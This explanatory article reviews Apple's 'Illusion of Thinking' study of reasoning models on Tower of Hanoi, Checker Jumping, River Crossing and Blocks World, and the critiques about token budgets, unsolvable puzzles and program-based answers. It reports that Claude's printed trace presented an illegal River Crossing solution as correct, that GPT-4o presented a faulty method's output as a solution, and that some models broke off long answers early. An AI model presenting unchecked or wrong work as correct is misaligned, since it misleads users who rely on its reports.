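# Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" puzzle study and the dispute over whether its tests were fair

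## What did Apple's researchers test, and what did they report?

*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple, is a study of how language models cope with logic puzzles as the puzzles get bigger. The researchers released it in June 2025 and revised it that November. They gave several models four simple puzzles at increasing sizes, and for each puzzle they found a size beyond which the models almost never produced a correct solution. They took this as evidence of a limit on how such models reason. Critics replied that the design of the tests had caused many of the failures, and the two sides have argued about it since.

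A language model reads and produces text in tokens, units about as long as a short word or part of one. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers, usually by rewarding it for answers that a program can check. Apple's researchers call this a "large reasoning model", or LRM. Researchers call the working the reasoning trace, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes it as a stream of synthetic text. A trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so whoever runs the model sets a token budget, the most tokens it may produce in one reply, including the trace.

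Apple's researchers tested early reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones have long since superseded them. Soon after the study appeared, according to Quanta Magazine, reasoning models were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Why puzzles

Developers mostly advertised reasoning models by their scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks. Shojaee and colleagues objected that benchmark problems and their answers circulate online and can leak into a model's training data, a problem called contamination. They also objected that nobody can make a competition problem slightly harder without changing anything else about it.

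Apple's researchers compared reasoning models with standard ones on mathematics problems, giving both the same amount of computation. They used a measure called pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Shin (2025), in a journal-club review also titled *The Illusion of Thinking*, explains that if a reasoning model uses 10,000 tokens per attempt and a standard model uses 1,000, a fair comparison gives the reasoning model one attempt and the standard model ten.

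On this measure, the two kinds of model scored about the same on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and their lead was larger on the 2025 edition. The lead may have grown because the newer problems were harder and long reasoning helped more, or because those problems had had less time to leak into training data. Human contestants scored better in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 problems were, if anything, easier. The models' scores alone could not show which explanation was right.

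The experimenter can raise a puzzle's size, N, one step at a time. Its rules fit in the prompt, and a short program can check every move. Puzzles do not avoid contamination entirely, though. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, points out that free code for the Tower of Hanoi is all over the web. Shojaee and colleagues also suggest that the models did much worse on one puzzle than on another because larger examples of the first are scarce online and the models had rarely seen or memorized any. This implies that memory may have helped on the other puzzle.

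### The four puzzles

**Tower of Hanoi** has three pegs, with N disks stacked on the first in order of size, the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, taking one disk at a time from the top of a peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves. The solver has to move the N − 1 smaller disks to the middle peg before moving the largest, then move them all again to put them back on top. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

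Apple's prompt included an example solution for three disks, with each move written as three numbers: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. The pegs are numbered 0, 1 and 2. Here is that solution worked through, with the disks on each peg listed from the bottom up.

| Move | As written | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1 | [1, 0, 2] | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
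| 2 | [2, 0, 1] | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | [1, 2, 1] | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | [3, 0, 2] | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | [1, 1, 0] | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | [2, 1, 2] | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7 | [1, 0, 2] | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

The first three moves put the two smaller disks on the middle peg, the fourth moves the largest disk to the far peg, and the last three stack the smaller disks on top of it. To solve the puzzle with ten disks, a model had to list at least 1,023 moves, each written as the same kind of triple.

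**Checker Jumping** uses a single row of squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue checkers on the right and one empty square between them. The goal is to swap the two colors. A checker may slide forward into the empty square or jump forward into it over one checker of the other color, but it may not move backward. The swap takes (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves, or N^2 + 2N. Each of the 2N checkers travels N + 1 squares, for a total of 2N(N + 1) squares. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, and each pass is a two-square jump, so there are N^2 jumps covering 2N^2 squares. The remaining 2N squares take 2N slides.

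**River Crossing** involves N actors and their N agents, who must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat cannot cross empty. It holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more. In the June version of the paper, some of these larger puzzles had no solution. The example in the prompt has two pairs and takes five crossings: pair 2 goes over, agent 2 comes back, both agents go over, agent 1 comes back, and pair 1 goes over.

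**Blocks World** starts with N lettered blocks in two stacks, with an empty space for a third. The solver can move only the top block of a stack and must build a single stack in a given order. With four blocks, A starts under B and C starts under D, and the finished stack must be D, B, C, A from bottom to top. Apple's researchers say the number of moves grows roughly linearly with N in both Blocks World and River Crossing.

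The number of moves required for a given N therefore depends on the puzzle. At N = 3, the Tower of Hanoi takes 7 moves, River Crossing 11 and Checker Jumping 15. But at N = 10, the Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves and Checker Jumping only 120.

### How the tests ran

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared two matched pairs of models. The first was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and off. The second was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, the standard model that DeepSeek built it from. The researchers chose these models because they could read their reasoning traces. OpenAI does not show o3-mini's traces, so they used that model, at its medium and high effort settings, only for measurements that didn't require traces, chiefly accuracy. They also ran some of the tests on a smaller reasoning model distilled from R1.

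Each model made 25 attempts at every size of every puzzle. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per reply. No model had tools, so none could run a program, and each had to write out the full list of moves as its answer. The prompts also asked the models to give a complete list of moves for any solution they considered in their reasoning traces, and scripts later extracted these solutions for checking.

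A separate simulator for each puzzle then replayed the solution from the starting position, checking that every move was legal and that the last one reached the goal. A single illegal move failed the whole attempt, and the simulator recorded its position, which the researchers call the first failure move. For the Tower of Hanoi, a legal solution counted even if it was longer than necessary.

The scoring is strict, and the sample is small. With 25 attempts, accuracy can only move in steps of four percentage points, and a score of 0 out of 25 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. A single zero would therefore be weak evidence that a model can't solve puzzles of that size, though zeros at several consecutive sizes are better evidence.

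### Three regimes and a collapse

Shojaee and colleagues describe three regimes. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and they used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better, because their longer working let them solve larger puzzles before failing. On large puzzles, both kinds scored zero, even with extra attempts.

Shin objects that Apple's researchers seem to have drawn the boundaries between the regimes after looking at the results, without an independent measure of difficulty. This is a fair complaint about the labels, since "hard" means little more here than "the size at which the models failed". But the shift in performance is still a finding, because the lead passes from standard models to reasoning models and then disappears as N rises, regardless of how the regimes are labeled.

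The accuracy collapse, the drop to about zero beyond a certain N, came at a different place in each puzzle:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on was nearly perfect at five disks. Marcus, reading Apple's graph, puts it below 80 percent at seven disks and almost never right at eight, with o3-mini on its high setting no better. Those two sizes take 127 and 255 moves.
- **River Crossing.** The same Claude model already failed at three pairs, a puzzle of 11 moves.
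- **Checker Jumping.** Shin describes a cliff here too, after the small sizes.
- **Blocks World.** The decline was more gradual. Shojaee and colleagues place complete failure, with or without thinking, above 40 blocks.

Within each puzzle, accuracy fell as the required solutions got longer, but this pattern did not hold across puzzles. The models succeeded in more than half of their attempts at Tower of Hanoi instances requiring roughly 100 moves, yet consistently failed River Crossing instances requiring roughly 10.

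The study's other main finding was that the reasoning models' traces got longer as the puzzle size N rose, then got shorter near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though the average trace was well under the token budget. Shojaee and colleagues saw this pattern in Claude, R1 and o3-mini. They treat the number of tokens in a trace as a measure of "reasoning effort" and describe the drop as a scaling limit.

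The token count is straightforward, but it is harder to interpret. A shorter trace could come from a model that stops partway through a long enumeration, settles on a wrong answer early, or does something else. Shin faults the study for not describing what the shorter traces contain, and notes that the averages obscure the variation between failed attempts, some of which used few tokens and others a great many.

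### Inside the traces

The researchers also examined the reasoning traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They took every candidate solution in a trace, recorded how far along it appeared, and checked it with the simulator. On easy puzzles, correct candidates tended to come early, with wrong ones after them. On moderate puzzles, the correct candidate came late, after several wrong ones. Past the point where accuracy collapsed, the traces contained no correct candidates. In the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of the candidates gradually fell over the course of the trace with one to three disks, rose slightly with four to seven, and stayed near zero with eight or more.

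The first of these patterns is known in the literature as "overthinking", which means that a model keeps producing text after it already has the answer. Shojaee and colleagues print an example for a Tower of Hanoi with two disks. The trace reaches the correct three moves almost at once, then goes through the same solution six more times before the final answer appears, partly because of what looks like a typing error in the statement of the goal.

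That example also exposes a weakness in the analysis. When the same list of moves appeared more than once in a trace, the researchers kept only the first occurrence. If a model found the right answer, confirmed it six times and then tried one wrong alternative, the data would show only the first right answer and the wrong alternative. This must bias the results for easy puzzles toward right answers early and wrong ones later, though nobody can tell by how much without the raw traces. Either way, the extra reasoning clearly wastes tokens.

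A second printed trace, for River Crossing with two pairs, shows a different kind of error. The puzzle needs only five crossings, but the model checks the rules incorrectly. It rejects legal positions, claiming that an actor's agent is absent when the agent is on the same bank. Later it accepts a crossing that leaves actor 1 with agent 2 and without agent 1, which the rules forbid, and its final answer presents the result as correct.

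### From the measurements to "fundamental barriers"

Apple's team measured how often the models' complete lists of moves passed a simulator, how many tokens the models produced before those lists, and where right and wrong candidate solutions appeared in the reasoning traces. Shojaee and colleagues infer from these measurements that the models fail to develop "generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond certain levels of complexity, and that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

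"The Illusion of Thinking" assumes that a failed list of moves reflects a failure of reasoning, but the model might instead have slipped while copying out a long list, stopped short of writing out a thousand moves, or been given a faulty puzzle. The researchers' best support for their reading is a further test in which they gave the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so that the models only had to carry out its steps, and accuracy did not improve. The researchers are more careful in their limitations section, where they grant that the puzzles cover "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" and that they had little access to the inner workings of the closed models.

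The November version keeps the sentence about fundamental barriers. Several other things changed:

- The authors dropped the Tower of Hanoi cases with more than 12 disks.
- They dropped the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs.
- They added a run at temperature zero. Temperature sets how much chance enters into a model's choice of each token, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. The original runs used a temperature of 1.
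- They added a test that supplies the algorithm for Checker Jumping, to go with the one for the Tower of Hanoi.
- They added replies to critics in an appendix.
- They toned down the abstract. In June it ended on "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", and by November "crucial" and "true" had gone.

In September 2026, Apple's web page for *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, still used the June wording as its abstract.

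## Did the models fail because the answers were too long?

The best-known objection to Apple's study is that the models ran out of room to write their answers. Opus and Lawsen (2025) raised it in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment dated June 10, 2025, within days of the study's release. "C. Opus" is Claude Opus, an Anthropic language model, and Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization.

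### A joke that readers took seriously

Lawsen meant the comment as a joke, and Claude Opus wrote most of it. Lawsen later told the story in an essay called *When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral*. The news site The Decoder quotes Lawsen as finding the attention "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, reproduces a passage on why the joke misfired. Lawsen had intended the comment as "obvious satire", but it looked just like serious submissions. A researcher had told Lawsen that they regularly had to review conference papers of about this quality.

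Many readers didn't realize the comment was a joke. Blackman (2025), in *Anthropic fires back*, first credited it to Anthropic as a company, and the article now carries a correction. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, complained that people were still sharing it as a real refutation after Lawsen had admitted it was a joke. As late as November 2025, Shin attributed it to Anthropic researchers, then added a correction six days later when a colleague at Anthropic pointed out the mistake.

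None of this shows whether the comment's arguments are sound. Marcus dismisses it as full of errors, while Kellogg and Shin both think it raised real problems with Apple's tests. It was right that some River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable, for instance, though the argument about length in its first version was wrong.

### How many tokens a solution takes

In that first version, Opus and Lawsen assumed that a model had to write out the full list of moves again at every step, so the number of tokens would grow with the square of the number of moves. At 5 tokens per move, they estimated that N disks would take 5 × (2^N − 1)^2 tokens plus a constant, and concluded that a budget of 64,000 tokens would run out at seven or eight disks. Apple's researchers had seen accuracy collapse at that point, so the explanation seemed to fit.

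But in its prompt, Apple asked for the complete list only with each candidate solution and in the final answer, not at every step. The formula doesn't fit Apple's results either. It implies that eight disks take about 325,000 tokens, five times the budget, yet Shojaee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of its eight-disk puzzles. Even seven disks would take about 80,600 tokens, so the formula puts the limit at six disks, and Opus and Lawsen miscalculated it.

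The second version of the comment has an appendix on the error. It replaces the square with linear growth, at about 10 tokens per move, which gives these figures:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to write the list once | Tokens to write it twice | Complete lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 | 1 |
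| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 | 0 |

No model could have finished its answer with 13 disks or more, however well it reasoned. The June version of Apple's paper went up to 20 disks, and its scores of zero above 12 disks are worthless as evidence about reasoning. The November version leaves them out. The 12-disk case is still doubtful because the list of moves fits in the token budget once, but a model that wrote it in the trace, as the prompt asked, and again in the answer would need about 82,000 tokens, which is over the budget.

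At eight disks, the list of moves takes up 4 percent of the budget, so the budget can't explain the collapse there. The second version of the comment concedes that a collapse before nine disks happens well below the limit.

A model has to write at least the list of moves, but a careful solver might also note the position of every disk after each move. The budget leaves room for about 250 tokens per move at eight disks, but only about 60 at ten and 16 at twelve, so a model that recorded every position could run short at ten disks. There is little sign that this happened, since most traces stayed well below the limit. The standard models, which had no long trace to use up their tokens, also failed from eight disks on.

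The most direct check is a rerun reported in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to eight disks, with a limit of only 30,000 tokens. No reply reached the limit, but accuracy still collapsed. The paper also repeats the quadratic formula from the first version of Lawsen's joke, even though it reports that the models used fewer tokens than the formula predicts.

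### Did the models stop early?

The comment's fallback argument is that a model may have room for the whole list and still not write it. Opus and Lawsen quote a reply that a user of the social network X got when repeating the Tower of Hanoi test. The model broke off with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A simulator that only checks moves would score this as a failure, although the model might have been able to continue.

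Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, saw something similar when he gave some of Apple's prompts to DeepSeek-R1 (*The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, 2025). With ten disks, R1 calculated near the start of its trace that the solution would take 1,023 moves, and wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible". It then looked for a shortcut and didn't find one. With fewer disks, R1 wrote a paragraph or two about how tedious the task would be before going through the moves, even when Goedecke told it to work through the sequence.

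Goedecke concludes that somewhere past eight or nine disks, the test stops measuring whether a model can work through the procedure and starts measuring whether it can invent a way to avoid it, which is a different and perhaps impossible task. He thinks this also explains why traces get shorter near the collapse, because a model writes a long trace when it works through a few dozen moves but not when it doesn't attempt a thousand.

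Others read the shorter traces in much the same way. The Decoder quotes Lawrence Chan of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, calling them "evidence of good judgment". Kevin Bryan, an economist quoted in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, compares the models to a person who has five minutes for a problem that needs an hour with pen and paper. That person would give a rough answer or use a rule of thumb, and Bryan says developers train reasoning models to do the same.

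This explanation is plausible for the Tower of Hanoi at ten disks. It explains the whole pattern much less well, because Shojaee and colleagues saw traces shorten in most of their experiments, including puzzles with short solutions. The models already failed at River Crossing with 11 moves and at Checker Jumping with 24, and both solutions are short enough to write out easily. Goedecke accepts this as the best reply to his post and grants that he focused too much on the Tower of Hanoi.

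There is also little evidence for early stopping, only one quoted reply and one person's tests of one model. The shortening was strongest in o3-mini, but its traces are hidden, so outsiders can't check whether it also stopped early because of the length. Apple's researchers also discarded replies that did not follow the requested format, without saying how many. They may have discarded replies that ended early with a remark about length instead of counting them as failures.

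Early stopping probably accounts for some of the shorter traces in the Tower of Hanoi, but it's hard to see how it could account for those in the other puzzles. Apple calls the drop in trace length a "scaling limit", but that term doesn't explain it.

### Where the first wrong move comes

Apple's main reply to the length objection relies on when the models made their first illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues report that at eight disks this typically happened around move 40 or 50 of 255 (their appendix gives both figures, in different places). At ten disks it happened around move 100 of 1,023.

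When a reply hits the token limit, the list of moves simply ends, and every move up to that point may be legal. At 10 tokens per move, the first 50 moves take about 500 tokens, so an answer that breaks the rules at move 50 has gone wrong long before the list itself could fill the token budget. An illegal move is also evidence against the simplest kind of early stopping, in which the model writes a correct beginning and then stops, because that would leave only legal moves.

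Length could still matter in two ways. First, a model might skip the middle of the list, for example by writing 40 correct moves, a comment such as "continue the pattern", and then the last few moves. Apple's extraction script removed comments, so the simulator would try to play the last moves straight after the fortieth and would very likely find an illegal one. Shojaee and colleagues do not mention such cases, but the raw replies would show whether there were any. Second, as Goedecke describes, a model might not work through the sequence in its trace because it is so long. It would then write the answer without having checked it, and would make mistakes that it might otherwise have avoided. Those mistakes would be real, but the length of the task would have helped to cause them.

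One of Apple's results bears on this second possibility. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got past move 100 with ten. Shojaee and colleagues call this inconsistent, but the puzzle's structure makes it stranger than they say. To move 12 disks to the far peg, the solver first has to move 11 to the middle peg, which requires first moving ten to the far peg. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are therefore the same as the ten-disk solution. If Claude had followed the standard method in the same way both times, it would have written the same opening moves and should have done about equally well on them.

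Running out of tokens can't explain an error at move 50. Apple attributes such errors to the models not applying a method consistently from one puzzle size to the next. But the opening moves are the same and only the number of remaining moves differs, so the result also fits a model approaching the task differently when it is very long. The comparison may also be partly noise, because the position of the first wrong move varied a lot between attempts, especially in the reasoning models, and Apple had at most 25 attempts at each size.

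### Tests that asked for only a few moves

If long answers caused the failures, models should do better when they can give the solution in small pieces. Two groups tried this.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi, with ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. They gave the model the current position and asked for a fixed, small number of moves instead of the whole solution. Each new request started from the position the previous moves had produced, until the model solved the puzzle or made a mistake. The success rate fell as the number of disks rose, and from about eight disks the model failed consistently, roughly where Apple's models had failed when writing the full list of moves.

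In a second experiment, the researchers had two copies of the model take turns. Each saw the other's latest moves in a shared memory and proposed the next few. The pair did worse, beginning to struggle at four disks, which takes only 15 moves to solve. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without reaching the goal.

With a single model, the average number of tokens per request rose with the number of disks, then dropped once the puzzle was too hard. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues think the model implicitly recognizes that it can't solve the puzzle. Their data don't establish this, because when a trial fails early, only its opening requests enter the average, and those may take fewer tokens than later ones. The pair of models used many tokens at every size, including sizes they couldn't solve, so models don't always write less when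 a puzzle is too hard for them.

Su and colleagues went further and had models work on a simulated Tower of Hanoi one move at a time. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without extended reasoning. The model called a function to move a disk, and the program blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The model also had the full history of its moves. It therefore never had to write a long list of moves or keep track of the disks itself.

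Accuracy still collapsed, and at fewer disks than when the same models wrote the whole solution in one reply. The models got stuck in loops. At eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position continued as it had before about 40 percent of the time. Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and of a player moving at random. As the number of disks grew, the models' choices became less like either player's. The researchers take this to mean that the models were repeating fixed habits rather than solving or exploring the puzzle.

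Both experiments show that models can fail at the Tower of Hanoi even when they don't have to write a long answer, but they give weaker evidence about why Apple's models failed. Asking for the solution in pieces shortens each answer but can add a new difficulty, since a model that starts from the middle has to work out which part of the solution it has reached. Su and colleagues suggest that writing the whole list of moves in one go may be easier, because the model can reproduce a solution it has seen in training. Apple's models also failed in a different way, by making illegal moves, while the pair of Gemini models and the models in the simulated puzzle mostly got stuck in loops.

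The samples are also small. A score of zero in ten trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent. Su and colleagues ran each test only once per model, and their move-by-move test included no reasoning models, which were the subject of Apple's claim. The Gemini experiment is therefore more relevant, though it covers only one model and one puzzle. It also required as many correct moves in total as Apple's test, so small errors had just as many chances to add up.

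## Were the puzzles solvable, and should a program count as an answer?

Some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Opus and Lawsen pointed this out in June 2025, and Apple's researchers removed those puzzles in November. The two sides still disagree about how much the mistake matters and whether a model that writes a program to solve a puzzle has solved it.

### When everyone can get across

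The river-crossing puzzle is solvable for any number of pairs if the boat holds four or more people. It is solvable for up to three pairs with a two-seat boat and up to five with a three-seat boat.

The limit follows from the rule about agents. When there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. With three seats, the solver can at best start by getting three actors across and then sending their three agents after them. A complete pair must then bring the boat back, leaving two pairs across, unless all three agents return, which undoes the last trip. Sending one pair over at a time gains nothing, because a pair has to come back each time. To make progress, all the agents still on the near bank must cross at once. With five pairs at the start, three agents remain and fit in the boat, but with six pairs, four remain, which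 is one too many.

Efimova (2018) proves the limit in *River Crossing Problems* by working out which positions the solver can reach from the start. Apple's researchers used a three-seat boat for every puzzle with four or more pairs, so every case from six pairs up was impossible. Their simulator scored all attempts at those cases as failures, and would have failed a reply that correctly said there was no solution.

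Opus and Lawsen go further and claim that models scored zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but they don't quote any reply in which a model did this. Even a reply of "impossible" would be weak evidence that the model had recognized the problem as unsolvable. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), three researchers at Pfizer, gave River Crossing to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini without tools. It failed every nontrivial case and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". A model that does this could be right about the six-pair puzzle by accident.

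In their reply, Shojaee and colleagues say that removing the impossible cases changes little, because the models mostly failed with three or more pairs. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings. Spahn and Zeilberger (2022), in *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem*, calculate that 11 is the minimum for a closely related puzzle with three missionaries, three cannibals and a two-seat boat. Efimova shows that a solution to either puzzle yields one of the same length for the other.

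Apple's claim that models failed at a short, solvable puzzle therefore still holds. The failures at six or more pairs show nothing, and the remaining cases don't get steadily harder. The boat has one more seat with four pairs than with three, and the shortest solutions for two, three, four and five pairs take 5, 11, 9 and 11 crossings.

### Two pairs, worked through

The smallest case is solvable and has a short solution, so neither length nor solvability can explain a failure on it. Here is the example solution from Apple's prompt, where a1 and a2 are the actors and A1 and A2 are their agents.

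| Crossing | In the boat | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, to the right | A2, a2 | A1, a1 | A2, a2 |
| 2, to the left | A2 | A1, a1, A2 | a2 |
| 3, to the right | A1, A2 | a1 | A1, A2, a2 |
| 4, to the left | A1 | A1, a1 | A2, a2 |
| 5, to the right | A1, a1 | empty | A1, a1, A2, a2 |

Every step is legal. Actor 2 is alone after the second crossing and actor 1 is alone after the third, but no actor is ever with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

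The River Crossing trace that Apple printed, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet checks the rules incorrectly, is an attempt at this puzzle. Claude sends pair 1 over, brings A1 back, sends pair 2 over, brings A2 back and finally sends both agents over. The third crossing is illegal because it puts A2 with a1 on the right bank while A1 is still on the left. Apple's note on the trace mistakenly places the violation on the left bank. After two crossings, Claude's position was the same as the one in the table except that the pairs were swapped, and sending both agents over next would have led to a solution.

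Earlier in the trace, Claude had tried sending pair 2 over and bringing A2 back, which are the first two crossings of the full solution given as an example in the prompt. It then rejected the position because it misapplied the rule, wrongly stating that a1 was without A1. Apple chose to print this one trace, which doesn't show how often Claude failed with two pairs, but it does show a real error in checking the rules.

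### A hundred pairs in a four-seat boat

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, who also ran the piece-by-piece Tower of Hanoi tests, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles, with ten trials of each. The model reliably solved puzzles with a four-seat boat and as many as 100 pairs, and it had little trouble with the two-seat boat. It did worst with the three-seat boat at four pairs and especially at five, where it also used the most tokens. They conclude that Apple's worst result depended on unsolvable puzzles, and that River Crossing is one of the model's strengths.

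The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat with four seats allows a simple method. One pair takes a second pair across, comes back for a third, and continues until everyone is over. Actors never leave their agents, so no position can break the rule. For N pairs, this takes N − 1 trips over and N − 2 trips back, or 2N − 3 crossings, which is 197 for 100 pairs. The solver has to notice this method and then write out a long, regular list without a mistake. Gemini's success is good evidence that a reasoning model can write nearly 200 correct moves when each one is easy to work out, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can search for a solution.

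Five pairs with a three-seat boat is a much better test of search. The only way through is the one described above, in which three actors cross before any agent stays on the far bank, their agents join them, one pair comes back, and the last three agents leave together. Gemini did worst on this case, which suggests that finding a solution was harder for it than writing one out.

Apple used a two-seat boat for three pairs, so the two-seat results matter for its surviving claim. They suggest that not all reasoning models of the time shared Claude's failure there. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable on River Crossing as the difficulty rose, while four others, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often failed from the study's second difficulty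 level onward.

### Long puzzles and hard puzzles

Apple's researchers compare the puzzles by "compositional depth", the number of moves in a solution. Opus and Lawsen object that a long solution can be easier to find than a short one.

The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but needs no search. On every odd-numbered move, the solver moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always going around the pegs in the same direction. That direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. On every even-numbered move, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. In River Crossing, by contrast, a solver with five pairs and three seats has up to 175 possible boatloads to choose from, and most of them break the rules or make no progress.

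Blocks World plans are short, but Opus and Lawsen note that finding the shortest one is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for finding it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and researchers know of no fast method for any NP-hard problem. Finding a plan close to the shortest is easy.

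Apple originally prompted the models to find the "minimum sequence of moves", but its simulator accepted any valid plan. A model that followed the instruction might have used its tokens looking for a shortest plan when a longer one would have passed. Opus and Lawsen don't show a trace in which this happened. The closest example in Apple's paper is the two-disk Tower of Hanoi trace, where Claude rechecks a correct answer partly because, it writes, the problem asked for the minimum.

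NP-hardness also concerns arbitrary arrangements of blocks, but Apple's puzzles all follow one pattern. The finished stack stands where the first stack stood, and its blocks come alternately from the top of the second stack and the top of the first. For an even number of blocks, a simple recipe works. The solver moves all but the bottom block of the first stack onto the second, moves the bottom block to the empty space, puts the other blocks back on top of it, and then builds the finished stack by taking blocks from the two stacks in turn. This takes 2N − 1 moves, or 79 for 40 blocks. Any solution needs at least 1.5N moves, because every block in the first stack has to leave and come back. The wording of the prompt was a flaw, but the puzzles were not hard in the way that "NP-hard" suggests.

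Apple responds to the argument about difficulty that it mainly compares sizes of the same puzzle, not different puzzles. This is a reasonable defense for the Tower of Hanoi, where a larger N means more moves of the same kind. It works less well for River Crossing, where the boat's capacity changes and the shortest solution doesn't steadily get longer. Shojaee and colleagues also compare different puzzles in their conclusion, which lists among the surprising results that a model made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only four in River Crossing.

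They add that River Crossing with three pairs has a far smaller search space than the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. This is true, since the first has 44 legal positions and the second has 6,561. But a solver who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi never has to search those positions, so the comparison doesn't show which puzzle is harder.

Apple's explanation that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare online seems doubtful for the version with three pairs and a two-seat boat, which is the classic one. Efimova traces it to a collection of problems from about 800 and notes that AI researchers have used such puzzles as examples since the 1960s. The people crossing were originally friends and their sisters, and later husbands and wives, so Apple's use of actors and agents may have made the puzzle less familiar.

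Difficulty may also depend on how much the solver has to check before each move. In Blocks World, the solver only has to look at the top of a stack, but in River Crossing it has to consider everyone on both banks. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, trained small language models on puzzles with N up to 7 and tested them on larger ones. Their best model solved 81 percent of the Blocks World puzzles with eight to ten blocks, but no model solved any River Crossing puzzle of any size. These models are far smaller than the ones Apple tested, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the errors in Claude's trace.

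### Programs as answers

Opus and Lawsen also asked several models to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks by writing a function in Lua, a programming language, that prints the solution. Listing all 32,767 moves would take about 328,000 tokens, five times Apple's budget. Opus and Lawsen report "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, all in under 5,000 tokens. They give no success rates and say they couldn't afford enough trials for a proper statistical test.

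Shojaee and colleagues reply that their ban on programs is like telling a student to work out an integral by hand. Software could supply the answer, but the teacher wants to know whether the student can do the steps. They also say that the models have probably memorized the program, since it is a standard exercise.

The second reply is strong for this puzzle because the function for 15 disks differs from the one for three by a single number, so there is no reason to expect accuracy to fall as N grows. Lawsen's test shows that the models could produce the method, by working it out or recalling it, but it can't show that they could carry it out for 32,767 moves, or even for 255.

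Khan and colleagues let models run the programs they wrote. They argue that Apple measured an "agentic gap", meaning that the models could reason about the puzzles but couldn't act on their plans and check the results. With access to Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o, a standard model, solved River Crossing for up to five pairs with a three-seat boat, including the case that o4-mini had failed without tools. They usually used a breadth-first search, which tries every position reachable in one crossing, then in two, and so on until it reaches the goal. For three pairs, however, the three-seat boat cuts the shortest solution from 11 crossings in Apple's version to 5.

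With 20 pairs and a four-seat boat, both GPT-4o and o4-mini treated a full search as impractical and first tried a shortcut that didn't work. GPT-4o ran its faulty method and presented the result as a solution. The program that o4-mini wrote simulated its first plan and detected the failure, and the model then switched to what Khan and colleagues call a "paired-couples" algorithm, which worked.

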